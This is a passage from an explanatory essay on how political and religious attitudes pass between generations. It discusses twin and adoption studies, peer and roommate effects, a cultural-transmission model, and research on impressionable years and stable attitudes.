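| Death penalty | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Democrats | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Property tax | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
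| Average of 28 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

On average, genes could account for a little over half of the resemblance between mothers and daughters (0.15 of 0.26). The share is about three-quarters for property tax, but a quarter for abortion and under a third for attitudes to the Democrats. Hatemi and his co-authors note that other twin studies found only a modest genetic effect on which party people support, and a larger one on how strongly they support it. This fits the earlier evidence that families pass on party labels by making them familiar.

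Property tax and nuclear power are issues too recent for genes specific to opinions on them to have evolved. Hatemi and his co-authors suggest that genes influence more general tendencies, such as sensitivity to threat or wariness of outsiders, and that how these affect opinions on an issue depends on how people in a society discuss it.

The last column is a rough guide, because the effects of genes do not always add up. Some genes have an effect only in combination with others. Identical twins share every such combination, but a parent passes on only half of their genes, which often breaks the combination up. Combinations can therefore make identical twins alike without making parents and children alike. This may be one reason why identical twins were more than twice as alike as fraternal twins in 10 of this survey's 56 comparisons between same-sex pairs. Among men, for example, the correlations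 for property tax were 0.50 for identical twins and 0.22 for fraternal twins, so the formula gives a shared environment of 2 × 0.22 − 0.50 = −0.06, although a share of the differences cannot be negative.

### Similar partners and similar treatment

The simple formulas also assume that parents are no more alike than strangers, but people tend to choose partners with similar politics. In the 2016 German study, the twins' mothers and fathers correlated at 0.45 for authoritarianism and 0.42 for social dominance. Kandler and his co-authors cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values.

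When parents have similar genes, their fraternal twins share more than half of the genes that matter for the attitude. Identical twins already share all of theirs, so the gap between the two kinds of twins shrinks, and the formula underestimates heritability and overestimates the shared environment. For example, if the relevant genes of the two parents correlate at 0.20, fraternal twins' genes correlate at ½ × (1 + 0.20) = 0.60 instead of 0.50. Heritability is then (rMZ − rDZ) / (1 − 0.60).

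The equal-environments assumption can bias the answer in the opposite direction. It holds that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the attitude being studied. But identical twins more often share a bedroom and friends, and if this makes their politics more similar, the formula wrongly counts the extra similarity as genetic.

The following table shows how much each problem could change the German estimates. The 0.20 and 0.05 are illustrations.

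| | Authoritarianism: heritability | Authoritarianism: shared environment | Social dominance: heritability | Social dominance: shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Parents' genes correlate at 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Similar treatment adds 0.05 to identical twins' correlation | 0.46 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.63 |

Genes remain important for authoritarianism in every row of the table, but a small violation of the equal-environments assumption would remove the whole genetic effect on social dominance.

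Researchers have tested the equal-environments assumption in several ways. In families that are mistaken about which kind of twins they have, blood tests predict how alike the twins are better than the family's belief does, which suggests that treating twins as identical does little by itself. *Not by Twins Alone* also compares fraternal twins with ordinary siblings, who are equally similar genetically. If growing up as a twin affects people's politics, fraternal twins should be more alike than ordinary siblings. Among female pairs they were slightly more alike (0.32 compared with 0.26), though some of this gap could arise because ordinary sisters differ in age. The comparison is indirect because it would not reveal treatment that only identical twins receive.

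When Hatemi and his co-authors added data from parents and siblings and corrected for measurement error, they attributed more of the differences in most attitudes to genes than studies of twins alone had. Critics had suspected that twin-only studies exaggerated genetic influence.

### Before and after leaving home

Most of these estimates come from adults. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) combined repeated surveys of twins through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before early adulthood. The shared environment, including what parents taught, became much more important between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable throughout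 adult life.

During adolescence, identical twins were no more alike politically than fraternal twins. For example, if both kinds correlate at 0.50, the formula gives a heritability of zero and a shared environment of 0.50. *Not by Twins Alone* uses this result to defend the equal-environments assumption. If similar treatment made identical twins politically alike, the effect should appear while they still live together, not after they move out. But identical twins could also stay in closer contact than fraternal twins as adults, which would produce the same pattern.

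The usual explanation for the change is that adults choose more of their own surroundings. A young woman who is cautious by temperament may share her liberal parents' opinions at 16, then move away and find friends and news that suit her better. Her identical twin would probably make similar choices. In a twin study, the resulting similarity counts as genetic even though friends and news helped to produce it, so genes can influence people's views through the surroundings they choose.

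Other German research partly supports this account. *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Political Orientation in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Hufer, Kornadt and colleagues, 2019) found a larger genetic component in left-right orientation among young adults than among adolescents. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* (Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues, 2018) found that genetic effects on taking part in politics and social life were also mostly larger among young adults.

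Kandler, Instinske and Bell therefore predicted, and registered in advance, that genes would matter more with age for authoritarianism and social dominance as well. Their data came from 1,440 German families and were collected between 2018 and 2020. The twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old, and many of their parents and siblings also took part. The prediction failed, as genetic differences in authoritarianism stayed fairly constant across the three age groups, while those in social dominance tended to be larger in the older groups, but not significantly so.

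The similarity in authoritarianism that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings or parents did increase with age, from negligible at 15 to significant among adult twins. Kandler and colleagues suggest that twins have the same friends or influence each other, perhaps because they talk more about politics as they get older.

This result is weaker evidence against the 2009 finding than it may seem. The study had limited power to detect differences between age groups, and it measured authoritarianism and social dominance with only four questions each, with reliabilities of about 0.6 and 0.5. Because the researchers compared different people at each age, they couldn't separate the effects of age from those of being born in 1990 rather than 2004. Authoritarianism may also develop differently from opinions on political issues.

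### When genes and home point the same way

Because the data included parents and siblings, Kandler and his co-authors could also estimate how much parents influence their children apart from genes. They found a significant effect for authoritarianism but none for social dominance. Genes, however, accounted for about as much of the differences in social dominance as in authoritarianism. This contradicts the very low heritability of social dominance in the 2016 figures and is another reason to distrust that number.

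For authoritarianism, genes and upbringing also reinforce each other. A mother who values obedience may pass on genes that incline her son the same way, and she may also run a strict home. Geneticists call this a passive gene-environment correlation, because the child receives both without choosing either. It adds a separate term to the differences between people:

total variance = genes + home + 2 × covariance of genes and home + everything else

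The covariance between genes and upbringing accounted for about 17 percent of the differences in authoritarianism after correction for measurement error. It depends on both, and would disappear if children grew up in homes unrelated to their genes. The simple twin formulas count it as shared environment because identical and fraternal twins both grow up in homes that match their parents' genes.

Kandler and his co-authors suggest that parents influence authoritarianism more than social dominance because obedience, discipline and religious practice are part of daily family life, while attitudes about which groups should rank above others matter mainly outside the home. Consistent with this, parents resembled each other more in authoritarianism than in social dominance. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

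### Adopted children

Adoption offers a more direct way to study upbringing, because adoptive parents raise children who did not inherit their genes. In the simplest version, researchers compare parent-child correlations in adoptive and biological families:

- correlation due to home and surroundings = adoptive correlation
- correlation due to genes = biological correlation − adoptive correlation

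For example, if the correlation were 0.45 in biological families and 0.25 in adoptive ones, genes would account for 0.20 of the 0.45, and the home and its surroundings for the other 0.25. The 0.20 would also include any passive gene-environment correlation, which adoptive families lack.

*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues, 2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families with children over 30 and measured seven political attitudes. For most of these attitudes, mothers and fathers had a significant influence through genes and a separate one through the home. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home mattered most for general political orientation and egalitarianism.

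By their thirties, most people have lived away from their parents for years, so the resemblance between adoptive parents and their children at this age suggests that parents' influence lasts after children leave home.

Swedish researchers have gone further by using official records that identify both the birth parents and the adoptive parents. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, studied everyone who stood for office in Sweden's ten elections from 1982 to 2014. They had data on about 10,000 adoptees born between 1960 and 1980 and about two million other people of the same age. Their model was:

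chance that an adoptee stands = a + b × (birth parent stood) + c × (adoptive parent stood)

Among people who were not adopted, those with a parent who had stood for office were more than twice as likely to stand themselves. Among adoptees, genes and the womb together had about as much effect on standing for office as everything after birth.

For children who grow up with their birth parents, the same people fill both roles, so the effect of having a parent who stood should equal b + c, and it roughly did. This match suggests that adoptees and their families were not very unusual.

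Oskarsson and his co-authors then tested possible explanations for these effects. Using scores from military conscription tests, they found that neither cognitive ability nor personality traits linked to leadership explained the effect of birth parents. The child's education did not explain the effect of adoptive parents. Adoptive mothers had a strong effect on their daughters, which suggests that daughters treated their mothers as role models.

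Adoption studies can also be biased. Social workers sometimes tried to place children with adoptive parents who resembled their birth parents, which would exaggerate the effects of both sets of parents. Most of the children moved in when they were 3 to 12 months old, so some of what the researchers attribute to birth could come from the first months of life. Few adoptees asked for information about their birth parents, so deliberate imitation of them probably explains little.

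The evidence on voting is less consistent. Oskarsson and colleagues cite an earlier Swedish study in which birth parents and adoptive parents contributed about equally to whether adoptees voted. Later Swedish work covering three elections found that upbringing had about twice as large an effect as birth. But in a small sample of American adoptees in their thirties, adoptive parents' political engagement did not significantly predict the adoptees' engagement on any of four measures, including voting, although a sample that small could easily have missed a moderate effect. Voting and standing for office are also behaviours, and don't directly measure values. A daughter can follow her father into politics but join a different party.

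### Why twin and adoption studies seem to disagree

Adoption studies often find that parents matter, while many twin studies find little effect of upbringing. Kornadt and her colleagues, for instance, reported that parents had almost no influence on political and social participation apart from the genes they passed on. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the Swedish adoption results, but point out that the studies differed in the participants' ages, the countries, the statistical models and the kind of participation, since voting is common and standing for office is rare.

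Part of the disagreement is about units. Adoption researchers often report correlations or slopes, whereas twin researchers report shares of variance, which come from squaring. Suppose a one-point difference in either parent's score changes the child's score by 0.20 points through upbringing alone, with all scores in standard deviations, and that the parents correlate at 0.45. Then:

- share of variance due to both parents = 0.20² + 0.20² + 2 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.12
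- correlation between one adoptive parent and the child = 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.29

A twin researcher might conclude that parents account for only 12 percent of the differences, while an adoption researcher reports a correlation of 0.29 for the same influence. That is about as high as the average correlation between parents and children for prejudice.

The two methods also define parental influence differently. Twin researchers estimate the shared environment, which covers any environmental influence that makes twins alike. A parent who treats two children differently can influence both without making them similar, and the researchers count that influence under "everything else". When they add data from parents, their models usually count only the effect of a parent's score on the child's score for the same attitude. If a father with no interest in religion sends his children to a religious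 school for its good results, these models will not count the effect on their beliefs as transmission from him.

Adoption studies separate genes from everything that happens after birth, but a correlation between adoptive parents and their children still combines the parents' teaching with shared surroundings and any influence the children have on their parents.

Adoptive parents may also be too similar to one another to reveal the full effect of the home. In Sweden they were somewhat better educated than birth parents and more likely to have white-collar jobs. If few adoptive homes are very poor or unsettled, researchers will underestimate how much such conditions matter in the wider population.

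### What heritability cannot say about a generation's average

Heritability describes differences between people, so it does not limit how much a whole generation's values can change. If a new curriculum raised every child's score by the same amount, both heritability and the parent-child correlation would stay the same.

An influence can be strong without appearing in a twin study. If every parent in a country taught honesty equally well, differences in upbringing would explain none of the differences in honesty among their children. Yet they might all be much more honest than they would have been without that teaching.

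Heritability can also change without any change in genes. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance and environmental differences contribute 6, heritability is 4 / 10 = 0.40. If schools and homes become more alike and the environmental part falls to 4, heritability rises to 4 / 8 = 0.50. PsyPost's *Genetic influence on political interest is stronger in high income families* describes a study in which genes accounted for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the differences in political interest, with a stronger influence in richer families. A single national figure can therefore hide large differences between groups.

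Religion is an especially clear case where differences between individuals and changes in the average have different causes. Willoughby and her co-authors found that religiousness was among the attitudes most influenced by genes, yet churchgoing in Britain fell from one generation to the next. A population's genes change very little in that time, so almost all of the fall must have come from changes in how people lived and what they learned.

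## Peers, schools and the surrounding society

Friends are one possible source of the changes that genes cannot explain. In 1982 Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and two colleagues tried to compare friends' influence with parents'. They gave undergraduate biology students 38 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about religion, politics, entertainment, sports, habits and beliefs, such as whether they believed in UFOs. The students asked their parents and two friends, one male and one female, to answer the same questions. Both parents replied for 203 students and both friends for 98.

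People resembled their families most closely in religion and politics. The table compares the 1982 correlations with those from the Australian survey by Tamariz and colleagues, which repeated the study between 2020 and 2023.

| | Parent and student | Friend and student |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, 1982 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Religion, Australia | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Politics, 1982 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Politics, Australia | 0.31 | 0.24 |

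In 1982, students resembled their parents less in entertainment and sports, and least in beliefs and habits. Correlations with friends ranged only from 0.05 to 0.20, but for sports and beliefs they were slightly higher than those with parents. Kashima notes that the two parents' influences mostly added together, so two parents with the same trait had no more effect than the sum of their separate influences.

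The two columns overlap, because a student from a Catholic family who went to a Catholic school will probably have Catholic friends. Tamariz and colleagues therefore predicted students' answers from their parents' and friends' answers together, in 582 groups with at least one parent and one friend. Each figure is the rise in a student's score, in standard deviations, when the parents' or friends' average is one standard deviation higher and the other average stays the same.

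| Subject | Parents | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Politics | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Environmentalism | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Health habits | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Social life | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Screen use | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reading | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Religion was the only area in which students were much more similar to their parents than to their friends. But students choose their friends, so the friends' column reflects similarity that existed before the friendship as well as influence. This may also explain why the Australian friends were more alike in religion than those of 1982, since students from abroad may have chosen friends of their own nationality. Phones and social media could also have increased friends' influence, but the survey did not test this.

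Other researchers have linked clothes, hairstyles, drinking and smoking to peers. *Context congruence* points out that transmission between peers can preserve information for only one generation. Slang that teenagers learn only from each other disappears when they grow up, unless younger children pick it up. A value can therefore last for centuries only if older people pass it on, though they need not be parents.

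Many of the Australian students differed from both their parents and their friends. Tamariz and colleagues divided people into those above and below the average score for religiosity, and estimated:

chance that a student is religious = 0.10 + 0.42 (if the parents are) + 0.18 (if the friends are)

Seventy percent of students with religious parents and friends would be religious, and 90 percent of those with non-religious parents and friends would be non-religious. For right-wing politics, the corresponding numbers were 0.14, 0.19 and 0.21. This means that 46 percent of students with right-wing parents and friends would be on the left, but only 14 percent of those with left-wing parents and friends would be on the right. The difference comes from factors the survey did not cover, such as teachers, the media and the students' own thinking.

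### A model of families and society

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) presents one version of a simple economic model of how families and the surrounding society together shape a population. Parents try to pass on their own trait, and children who don't take it from them learn from other people.

Suppose everyone belongs to group i or group j and has one child. Let q(i) be group i's share of the population, and d(i) the probability that a child in group i takes the trait directly from the parent. Otherwise, with probability 1 − d(i), the child copies a random member of society, who belongs to group i with probability q(i). Then:

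- chance that a child of group i keeps the trait: P(ii) = d(i) + (1 − d(i)) × q(i)
- chance that a child of group j joins group i: P(ji) = (1 − d(j)) × q(i)

Take a religious minority that makes up 20 percent of the population, with d = 0.3, and a majority with d = 0.1:

- minority children who keep the trait: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44
- majority children who join the minority: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- minority's share of the next generation: 0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.232

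The minority loses 56 percent of its children but still grows from 20 to 23.2 percent, because the majority has four times as many children and 18 percent of them join. Putting the two formulas together gives the change in general:

change in q(i) = q(i) × (1 − q(i)) × (d(i) − d(j))

The group with the higher d grows. If these probabilities never changed, a minority with the higher d would eventually include nearly everyone, so lasting diversity requires its advantage to shrink as it grows.

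Bisin and Verdier assume that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning that they care about their children but judge their children's lives by their own preferences. A devout mother, for example, thinks her daughter will be better off devout, and will spend time and money to make this more likely. How much her effort helps depends on how common devoutness is around her. Suppose the minority is 20% of the population. Raising d, the chance that parents pass on the trait directly, by 0.10 raises the chance that a minority child keeps the trait by 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. For a majority child the increase is only 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, because most children whom majority parents fail to influence would copy someone from the majority anyway.

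Minority parents therefore get four times as much from the same success at home. If V is the value parents place on a child who shares their trait, and effort costs ½k × d², they do best by raising d until the extra benefit equals the extra cost:

- V × (1 − q) = k × d
- d = (V / k) × (1 − q), where q is the share of the parents' own group

In the example, V/k is 0.375 for the minority (0.3 / 0.8) and 0.5 for the majority (0.1 / 0.2). Minority parents succeed three times as often even though they care somewhat less about passing on the trait, or find it harder. As the minority grows, its parents try less and majority parents try more. The minority would reach about 34 percent after five generations and level off at 43 percent, where both groups have d = 0.21.

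This result depends on parents making less effort to pass on their trait when more people around them share it, which economists call cultural substitution. If they instead make more effort in that case (cultural complementarity), the larger group has the higher d, all else being equal, and grows until the minority is gone.

### Do minority parents try harder?

The evidence on which of these is right is scattered. Bisin and Verdier (2023) reviewed only the theory and left an organised survey of the empirical work for later. In *Economic Models of Cultural Transmission* (2025), a more recent overview, they treat newer models as extensions that change either what parents want or how transmission works.

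*Intergenerational transmission of religion* (2016) predicts that religious parents put more effort into passing on their religion when more of their child's friends are religious, which is the reverse of the usual prediction. This could happen if lessons at home work better when friends reinforce them. Devout parents whose child has mostly secular friends might then give up sooner than the standard model implies.

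In *The Culture-Transmission Motive in Immigrants*, Mchitarjan and Reisenzein (2015) asked 844 first- and second-generation immigrants whether they wanted to pass on their culture of origin. Most did, and the wish was only slightly weaker among those who had lived longer in their new country (a correlation of −0.10). People with a stronger wish were more ready to act if their child grew distant from the culture or if public schools did not teach its language.

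The survey supports the idea that minority parents make an effort, but it had no majority group for comparison, so it can't show that they make more effort than majority parents. The respondents found the survey on a website for small paid online jobs, so they may not be typical immigrants.

The Pew retention rates given earlier allow a rough check. Rearranging the formula for P(ii) gives:

implied d = (retention rate − q) / (1 − q)

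If q is the share of adults who grew up in each religion, the implied d is 0.38 for Catholics and 0.44 for Protestants. It is about 0.75 for Jews and 0.53 for Latter-day Saints, groups so small that q hardly affects the result. The smaller groups seem to have a higher d. The implied d is also high for the unaffiliated, at 0.69, though few of their parents can have worked hard to raise children without a religion. American society was becoming more secular at the time, which would raise this figure without any effort from parents.

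The assumption that children copy a random member of society is also doubtful. Kashima describes a study of family obligations among young people in eight European countries, the United States and Australia. Young immigrants' parents influenced them, as did peers and other adults from their own ethnic group, but there was no sign of influence across ethnic lines. If the minority makes up half of the people a minority child might copy, instead of 20 percent, the chance of keeping the trait in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Minority parents can therefore do a lot to pass on a trait by choosing a neighbourhood or a school, even if they have little success at home.

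Boehnke's comparison of children with unrelated parents and peers gives some support to another of the model's assumptions, that children take more from society when they get less from home. Children's values were closer to those of these unrelated people when their own parents disagreed with each other.

### When students don't choose their company

Studying peers who were assigned to each other, randomly or by an outside party, helps researchers separate peer influence from the choice of friends. In *College roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology*, Strother, Piston and colleagues (2020) studied first-year students whose universities had assigned them to live together. More than 1,600 students at two large American universities answered surveys seven months apart, according to Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political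 views*.

College roommates moved slightly towards each other's political views. *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother, 2021) reports that only 24 percent of students changed their ideological label. Among those whose roommate had different politics, more than three-quarters kept the same label. Roommates therefore seem to have influenced mainly the direction in which students changed, rather than how many changed.

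Unlike students at Bennington College in the 1930s, the students as a whole did not move left. The share who called themselves liberal or far left fell from 47 to 44 percent, and the share on the right rose from 18 to 19 percent. The data are from 2009–10, as Strother acknowledges in PsyPost's *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time*, so today's more divided students might react differently. Seven months is also short compared with the years children spend with their parents.

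Yann Algan and colleagues studied French students whom a university had randomly assigned to preparation classes. They concluded that friendship substantially narrowed the gap between students' political views (described in Feldman, Hjerm and colleagues, 2025, *Political Socialization and Social Networks*).

Researchers in Swedish schools have followed pupils over time, along with the friends they named. A study in seven schools found that having friends who were hostile to foreigners made adolescents more hostile themselves, and that having tolerant friends made them more tolerant. In another study, by Marta Miklikowska, parents' views predicted changes in adolescents' attitudes to immigrants, but friends' views did so only in early adolescence. However, pupils who are already changing their minds may choose new friends who share their views, which could produce part of this pattern.

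### Parents and friends compared

Feldman and colleagues measured the influence of parents and friends together. In February 2024 they surveyed 419 students in a first-year statistics course in the Balearic Islands. The students recruited 3,751 friends, 529 parents and 279 siblings to answer a shorter questionnaire.

Students choose similar friends, so the researchers first estimated how personality, age, sex, nationality and language affected who became friends with whom, and adjusted for this. Friends also influence each other, so a match between two friends doesn't show who influenced whom. Suppose Marta befriends Pau on the course, and Pau has old school friends whom Marta has never met. If those friends' views predict Pau's, and the part of Pau's views that they predict also predicts Marta's, then Pau has probably influenced Marta. This works only if Pau's school friends have no other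 connection with Marta's views, which is hard to guarantee on an island where people share the same local news.

The table gives the results, with approximate 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors. Effects on the two attitudes are in standard deviations. The last row gives the change in a student's probability of supporting the conservative People's Party or the far-right Vox if all of their friends or parents support these parties instead of none.

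| Outcome | Effect of friends | Effect of parents |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigrant sentiment | 0.33 (−0.02 to 0.67) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| Authoritarianism | 0.23 (−0.17 to 0.64) | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |
| Voting for the right | 0.53 (0.01 to 1.05) | 0.45 (0.30 to 0.60) |

The estimate for friends is larger in every row, but the ranges overlap so much that parents could easily matter more. Each analysis included only about 130 to 150 students, because many others had no parent who answered or no friend on the course who did. Students also earned bonus marks for recruiting people, which may have encouraged careless answers.

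Even if the estimates are right, one parent matters more than one friend, and friends have a large combined effect because there are many of them. If one of a student's five friends switched to the right, the student's chance of voting for the right would rise by about 11 percentage points (0.53 × 0.2). If one of two parents switched, it would rise by about 23 points (0.45 × 0.5).

Leaving friends out of the analysis can also make parents look more influential. When Feldman and colleagues left them out, parents' estimated effect on anti-immigrant sentiment rose by 36 percent, from 0.20 to 0.27. Their estimated effect on voting fell slightly, so the error can go in either direction. Most of the family surveys described earlier had no data on friends.

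Measuring only one friend, by contrast, understates the influence of peers. In 1980 Kent Tedin found that parents had more influence than a best friend on which party American adolescents supported, and called the friend's effect "essentially spurious". On marijuana laws, parents and the best friend had about equal influence. This fits the idea that parents pass on party loyalty well because it is old and familiar, while young people work out newer issues with their friends. But a best friend is a poor guide to a whole circle of friends. In the Spanish data, using one friend instead of all the friends named on the course lowered the estimated effect on anti-immigrant sentiment by 27 percent.

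### What schools and institutions add

Hess and Torney ranked the school above the family as an influence, but comparisons between individual students give this little support. Simons and colleagues, for example, found that prejudice was less closely related to teachers' norms than to those of peers. Feldman and colleagues asked students how much the adults at their school had stressed authoritarian qualities. The answers did not significantly predict anti-immigrant sentiment, authoritarianism or voting.

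Like heritability estimates, these comparisons would miss the effect of a curriculum that changed every pupil's views equally. To detect it, researchers need a curriculum that changes at different times in different regions. They can then check whether views shift between the last cohort taught the old material and the first taught the new, compared with the same cohorts in regions where the curriculum had not changed.

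Laboratory experiments show how a group can keep a practice going without families. Kashima describes one in which groups of three judged how far a point of light moved in the dark. The light was still but appeared to move. Two of the three worked for the researchers and claimed to see large movements, and the real participant soon reported them too. The researchers then replaced the members one at a time. Newcomers went on reporting unusually large movements even after everyone from the original group had left.

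In a later version, the sociologist Lynne Zucker told participants to think of the group as an organisation whose work continues when its members leave. This made newcomers more likely to adopt the earlier judgements. The experiments show that an institution can pass on judgements even when its members are unrelated, but not how easily a school or a church can change moral and political views, which people probably hold more firmly than their guesses about a light.

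## Formative years and lasting effects of events

Friends, schools and public events may influence people more at some ages than at others. The Michigan students of 1965 moved away from their parents' party mostly between 18 and their mid-twenties, and much more slowly after that. Many social scientists think whole cohorts follow a similar pattern, and that the events of people's youth affect their politics for life.

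The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave this idea its classic form in the 1920s. He argued that each new cohort makes "fresh contact" with a society that older people already take for granted, and carries those first impressions through life. In 1965 the demographer Norman Ryder used the idea to explain how societies change as new cohorts arrive. Keskintürk (2026), in *Generational Imprinting*, notes that later writers often simplify Ryder by assuming that cohorts become different only in youth, while Ryder thought this could happen at any age.

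Researchers have proposed three main versions of how openness to change depends on age:

| Version | When people make lasting changes | What a major event should do |
|---|---|---|
| Early fixation | Before adulthood | Leave a mark mainly on people who were still children |
| Impressionable years | Mostly in the late teens and early twenties | Leave a mark mainly on people who were then young adults |
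| Lifelong openness | At any age | Change people of all ages, so that no lasting gap opens between cohorts |

Some researchers think openness fades gradually throughout life, a hypothesis they call increasing persistence. It is hard to tell apart from the impressionable years hypothesis without many interviews at every age.

### Early tests

Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin published the best-known test in 1989. They used American election surveys that had interviewed the same adults several times, and separated real changes of opinion from random error. Political attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults, but soon became much more stable and remained so. This supported the idea of impressionable years over that of a gradual decline in openness to change. However, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) point out in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* that methods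 like this one assume a change of opinion lasts until something else changes it.

Theodore Newcomb studied how long such changes last. In the 1930s he followed women at Bennington College in Vermont, most of them from wealthy, conservative families. Many moved left during their years among liberal teachers and students. Newcomb found around 1960 that most had kept their new views, and a follow-up in the 1980s found much the same. But many had married liberal men and made liberal friends, which may be why their views lasted. The women had also chosen Bennington, and a single small college is weak evidence about young people in general.

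Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo studied recessions, which young people do not choose. They compared Americans who had lived through a regional recession between the ages of 18 and 25 with people of the same age from regions without one. Those who had experienced a recession were more likely to believe that success depends on luck and to want the government to redistribute income, and the difference lasted. Comparing regions helps separate age, period and cohort effects, because people born in the same year had different experiences.

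### Weighing events by age

In *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021) estimated how much events influence voters at each age. They started with American polls in which support varied with age in puzzling ways. Among white voters in 2012, support for the Republican candidate rose from age 24 to 45, fell until 60 and then rose again. In other elections, the peaks came at different ages. When they plotted the five elections from 2000 to 2016 by year of birth instead of age, the curves nearly coincided. Support for Republicans peaked among people born around 1941 and 1968, and was lowest among those born around 1952.

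To explain these curves, Ghitza and his co-authors treated each voter's preference as a running tally of the events that voter had lived through. They used the president's approval rating as a measure of events. A Republican president with 71 percent approval scores +21, the distance from 50, while a Democratic president with the same approval scores −21. Then:

generational score = sum over all ages of (weight of that age × approval score in that year)

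Suppose each year between ages 14 and 24 has a weight of 3 and each later year a weight of 1. A young woman who spends eight of her impressionable years under a Democrat with 60 percent approval has a score of 8 × 3 × (−10) = −240. She would then need 24 years of equally popular Republican presidents to return to zero.

The researchers used 215,693 survey responses covering the elections from 1960 to 2016 to estimate how much political events at each age affected voters' later preferences. Events between the ages of 14 and 24 mattered most, and a generation's preference was largely fixed by age 40. White voters born in 1952, who grew up under Kennedy and Johnson, were consistently 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than those born in 1968. The age pattern was strongest among white voters outside the South and fairly weak among minority voters.

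The model avoids the age-period-cohort problem by replacing birth year with a measure of what each cohort experienced. This works only if presidential approval reflects the events that matter, and if a year at age 18 had as much influence in 1965 as in 2005. The model accounts for more than 80 percent of the variation in voting trends, which are averages for large groups. It predicts individual votes much less well because people born in the same year disagree widely.

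The gradual decline until 40 also suggests that the impressionable years do not end abruptly at 25. Smaller surveys could not have established this. In an earlier attempt described by Ghitza and colleagues, Larry Bartels and Simon Jackman used a single series of election surveys and got weights that switched between positive and negative, almost none of them distinguishable from zero.

### Settled dispositions or active updating?

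Voting records of whole cohorts cannot show how often individual adults change their minds. Kiley and Vaisey tested this with two simple models. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer and adjust it in response to new influences. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and current influences move the answer only temporarily:

- active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influence
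- settled dispositions: answer now = personal baseline + temporary influence

The models make different predictions when people answer the same question three times. Suppose a man rates his support for a policy as 2 and then, two years later, as 4. If he has updated his view, the best guess for his third answer is 4. If he has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good clues to his baseline, and the best guess is 3. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two models in one equation:

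expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The important number, φ, is 0.5 if the two earlier answers are equally informative, as they should be if dispositions are settled, and rises towards 1 if people update their views.

They applied this equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults three times each over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 questions, about 40 percent. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

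One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If people's underlying views were settled, about half of those 257, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1 percent of the sample showed a lasting change. If everyone who had really changed kept the new answer, and the others kept it half the time, there were 37 real changes (37 + 220 / 2 = 147), which is still under 2 percent of the sample.

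Lasting change was more common on some questions. People who changed party, started going to church or bought a gun tended not to change back, perhaps because friends, a congregation or owning the gun reinforced the change. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. Support for legal marijuana was growing too, but few individuals seemed to change their minds about it.

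Only 22 of the questions with some updating showed a consistent age difference, and on eight of these older people updated more. Several others fit the impressionable years hypothesis. For example, people stopped updating after age 30 on whether they call themselves liberal or conservative and on whether most people can be trusted. On health care spending, older adults updated less than younger ones but did not stop. On the 75 questions without any updating, people may have settled their views before 18, but the survey included no one under 18.

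In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) found even stronger support for settled dispositions. They analysed the same 183 questions separately in each group of respondents, which gave 536 sets of answers. Their new method used the pattern across all three interviews, whereas the old one only predicted the third. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71 percent of cases and active updating in 16 percent, while the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every group for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

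The second study checks the statistics of the first, but it is not independent evidence because it used the same people and questions. It does help with one weakness of the first study, which would not count an event that moved everyone equally as updating, because the event would only change α in the equation. Vaisey and Kiley also tested a model with no lasting individual change and no shift in the average, and it still fitted 83 percent of cases acceptably.

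Four years may also be too short to detect slow change that could affect many people over a lifetime. If 1 percent of adults made a lasting change on a question every two years, and each person's chance stayed the same, about 22 percent would have changed at least once after fifty years (1 − 0.99²⁵).

### Longer studies of adults

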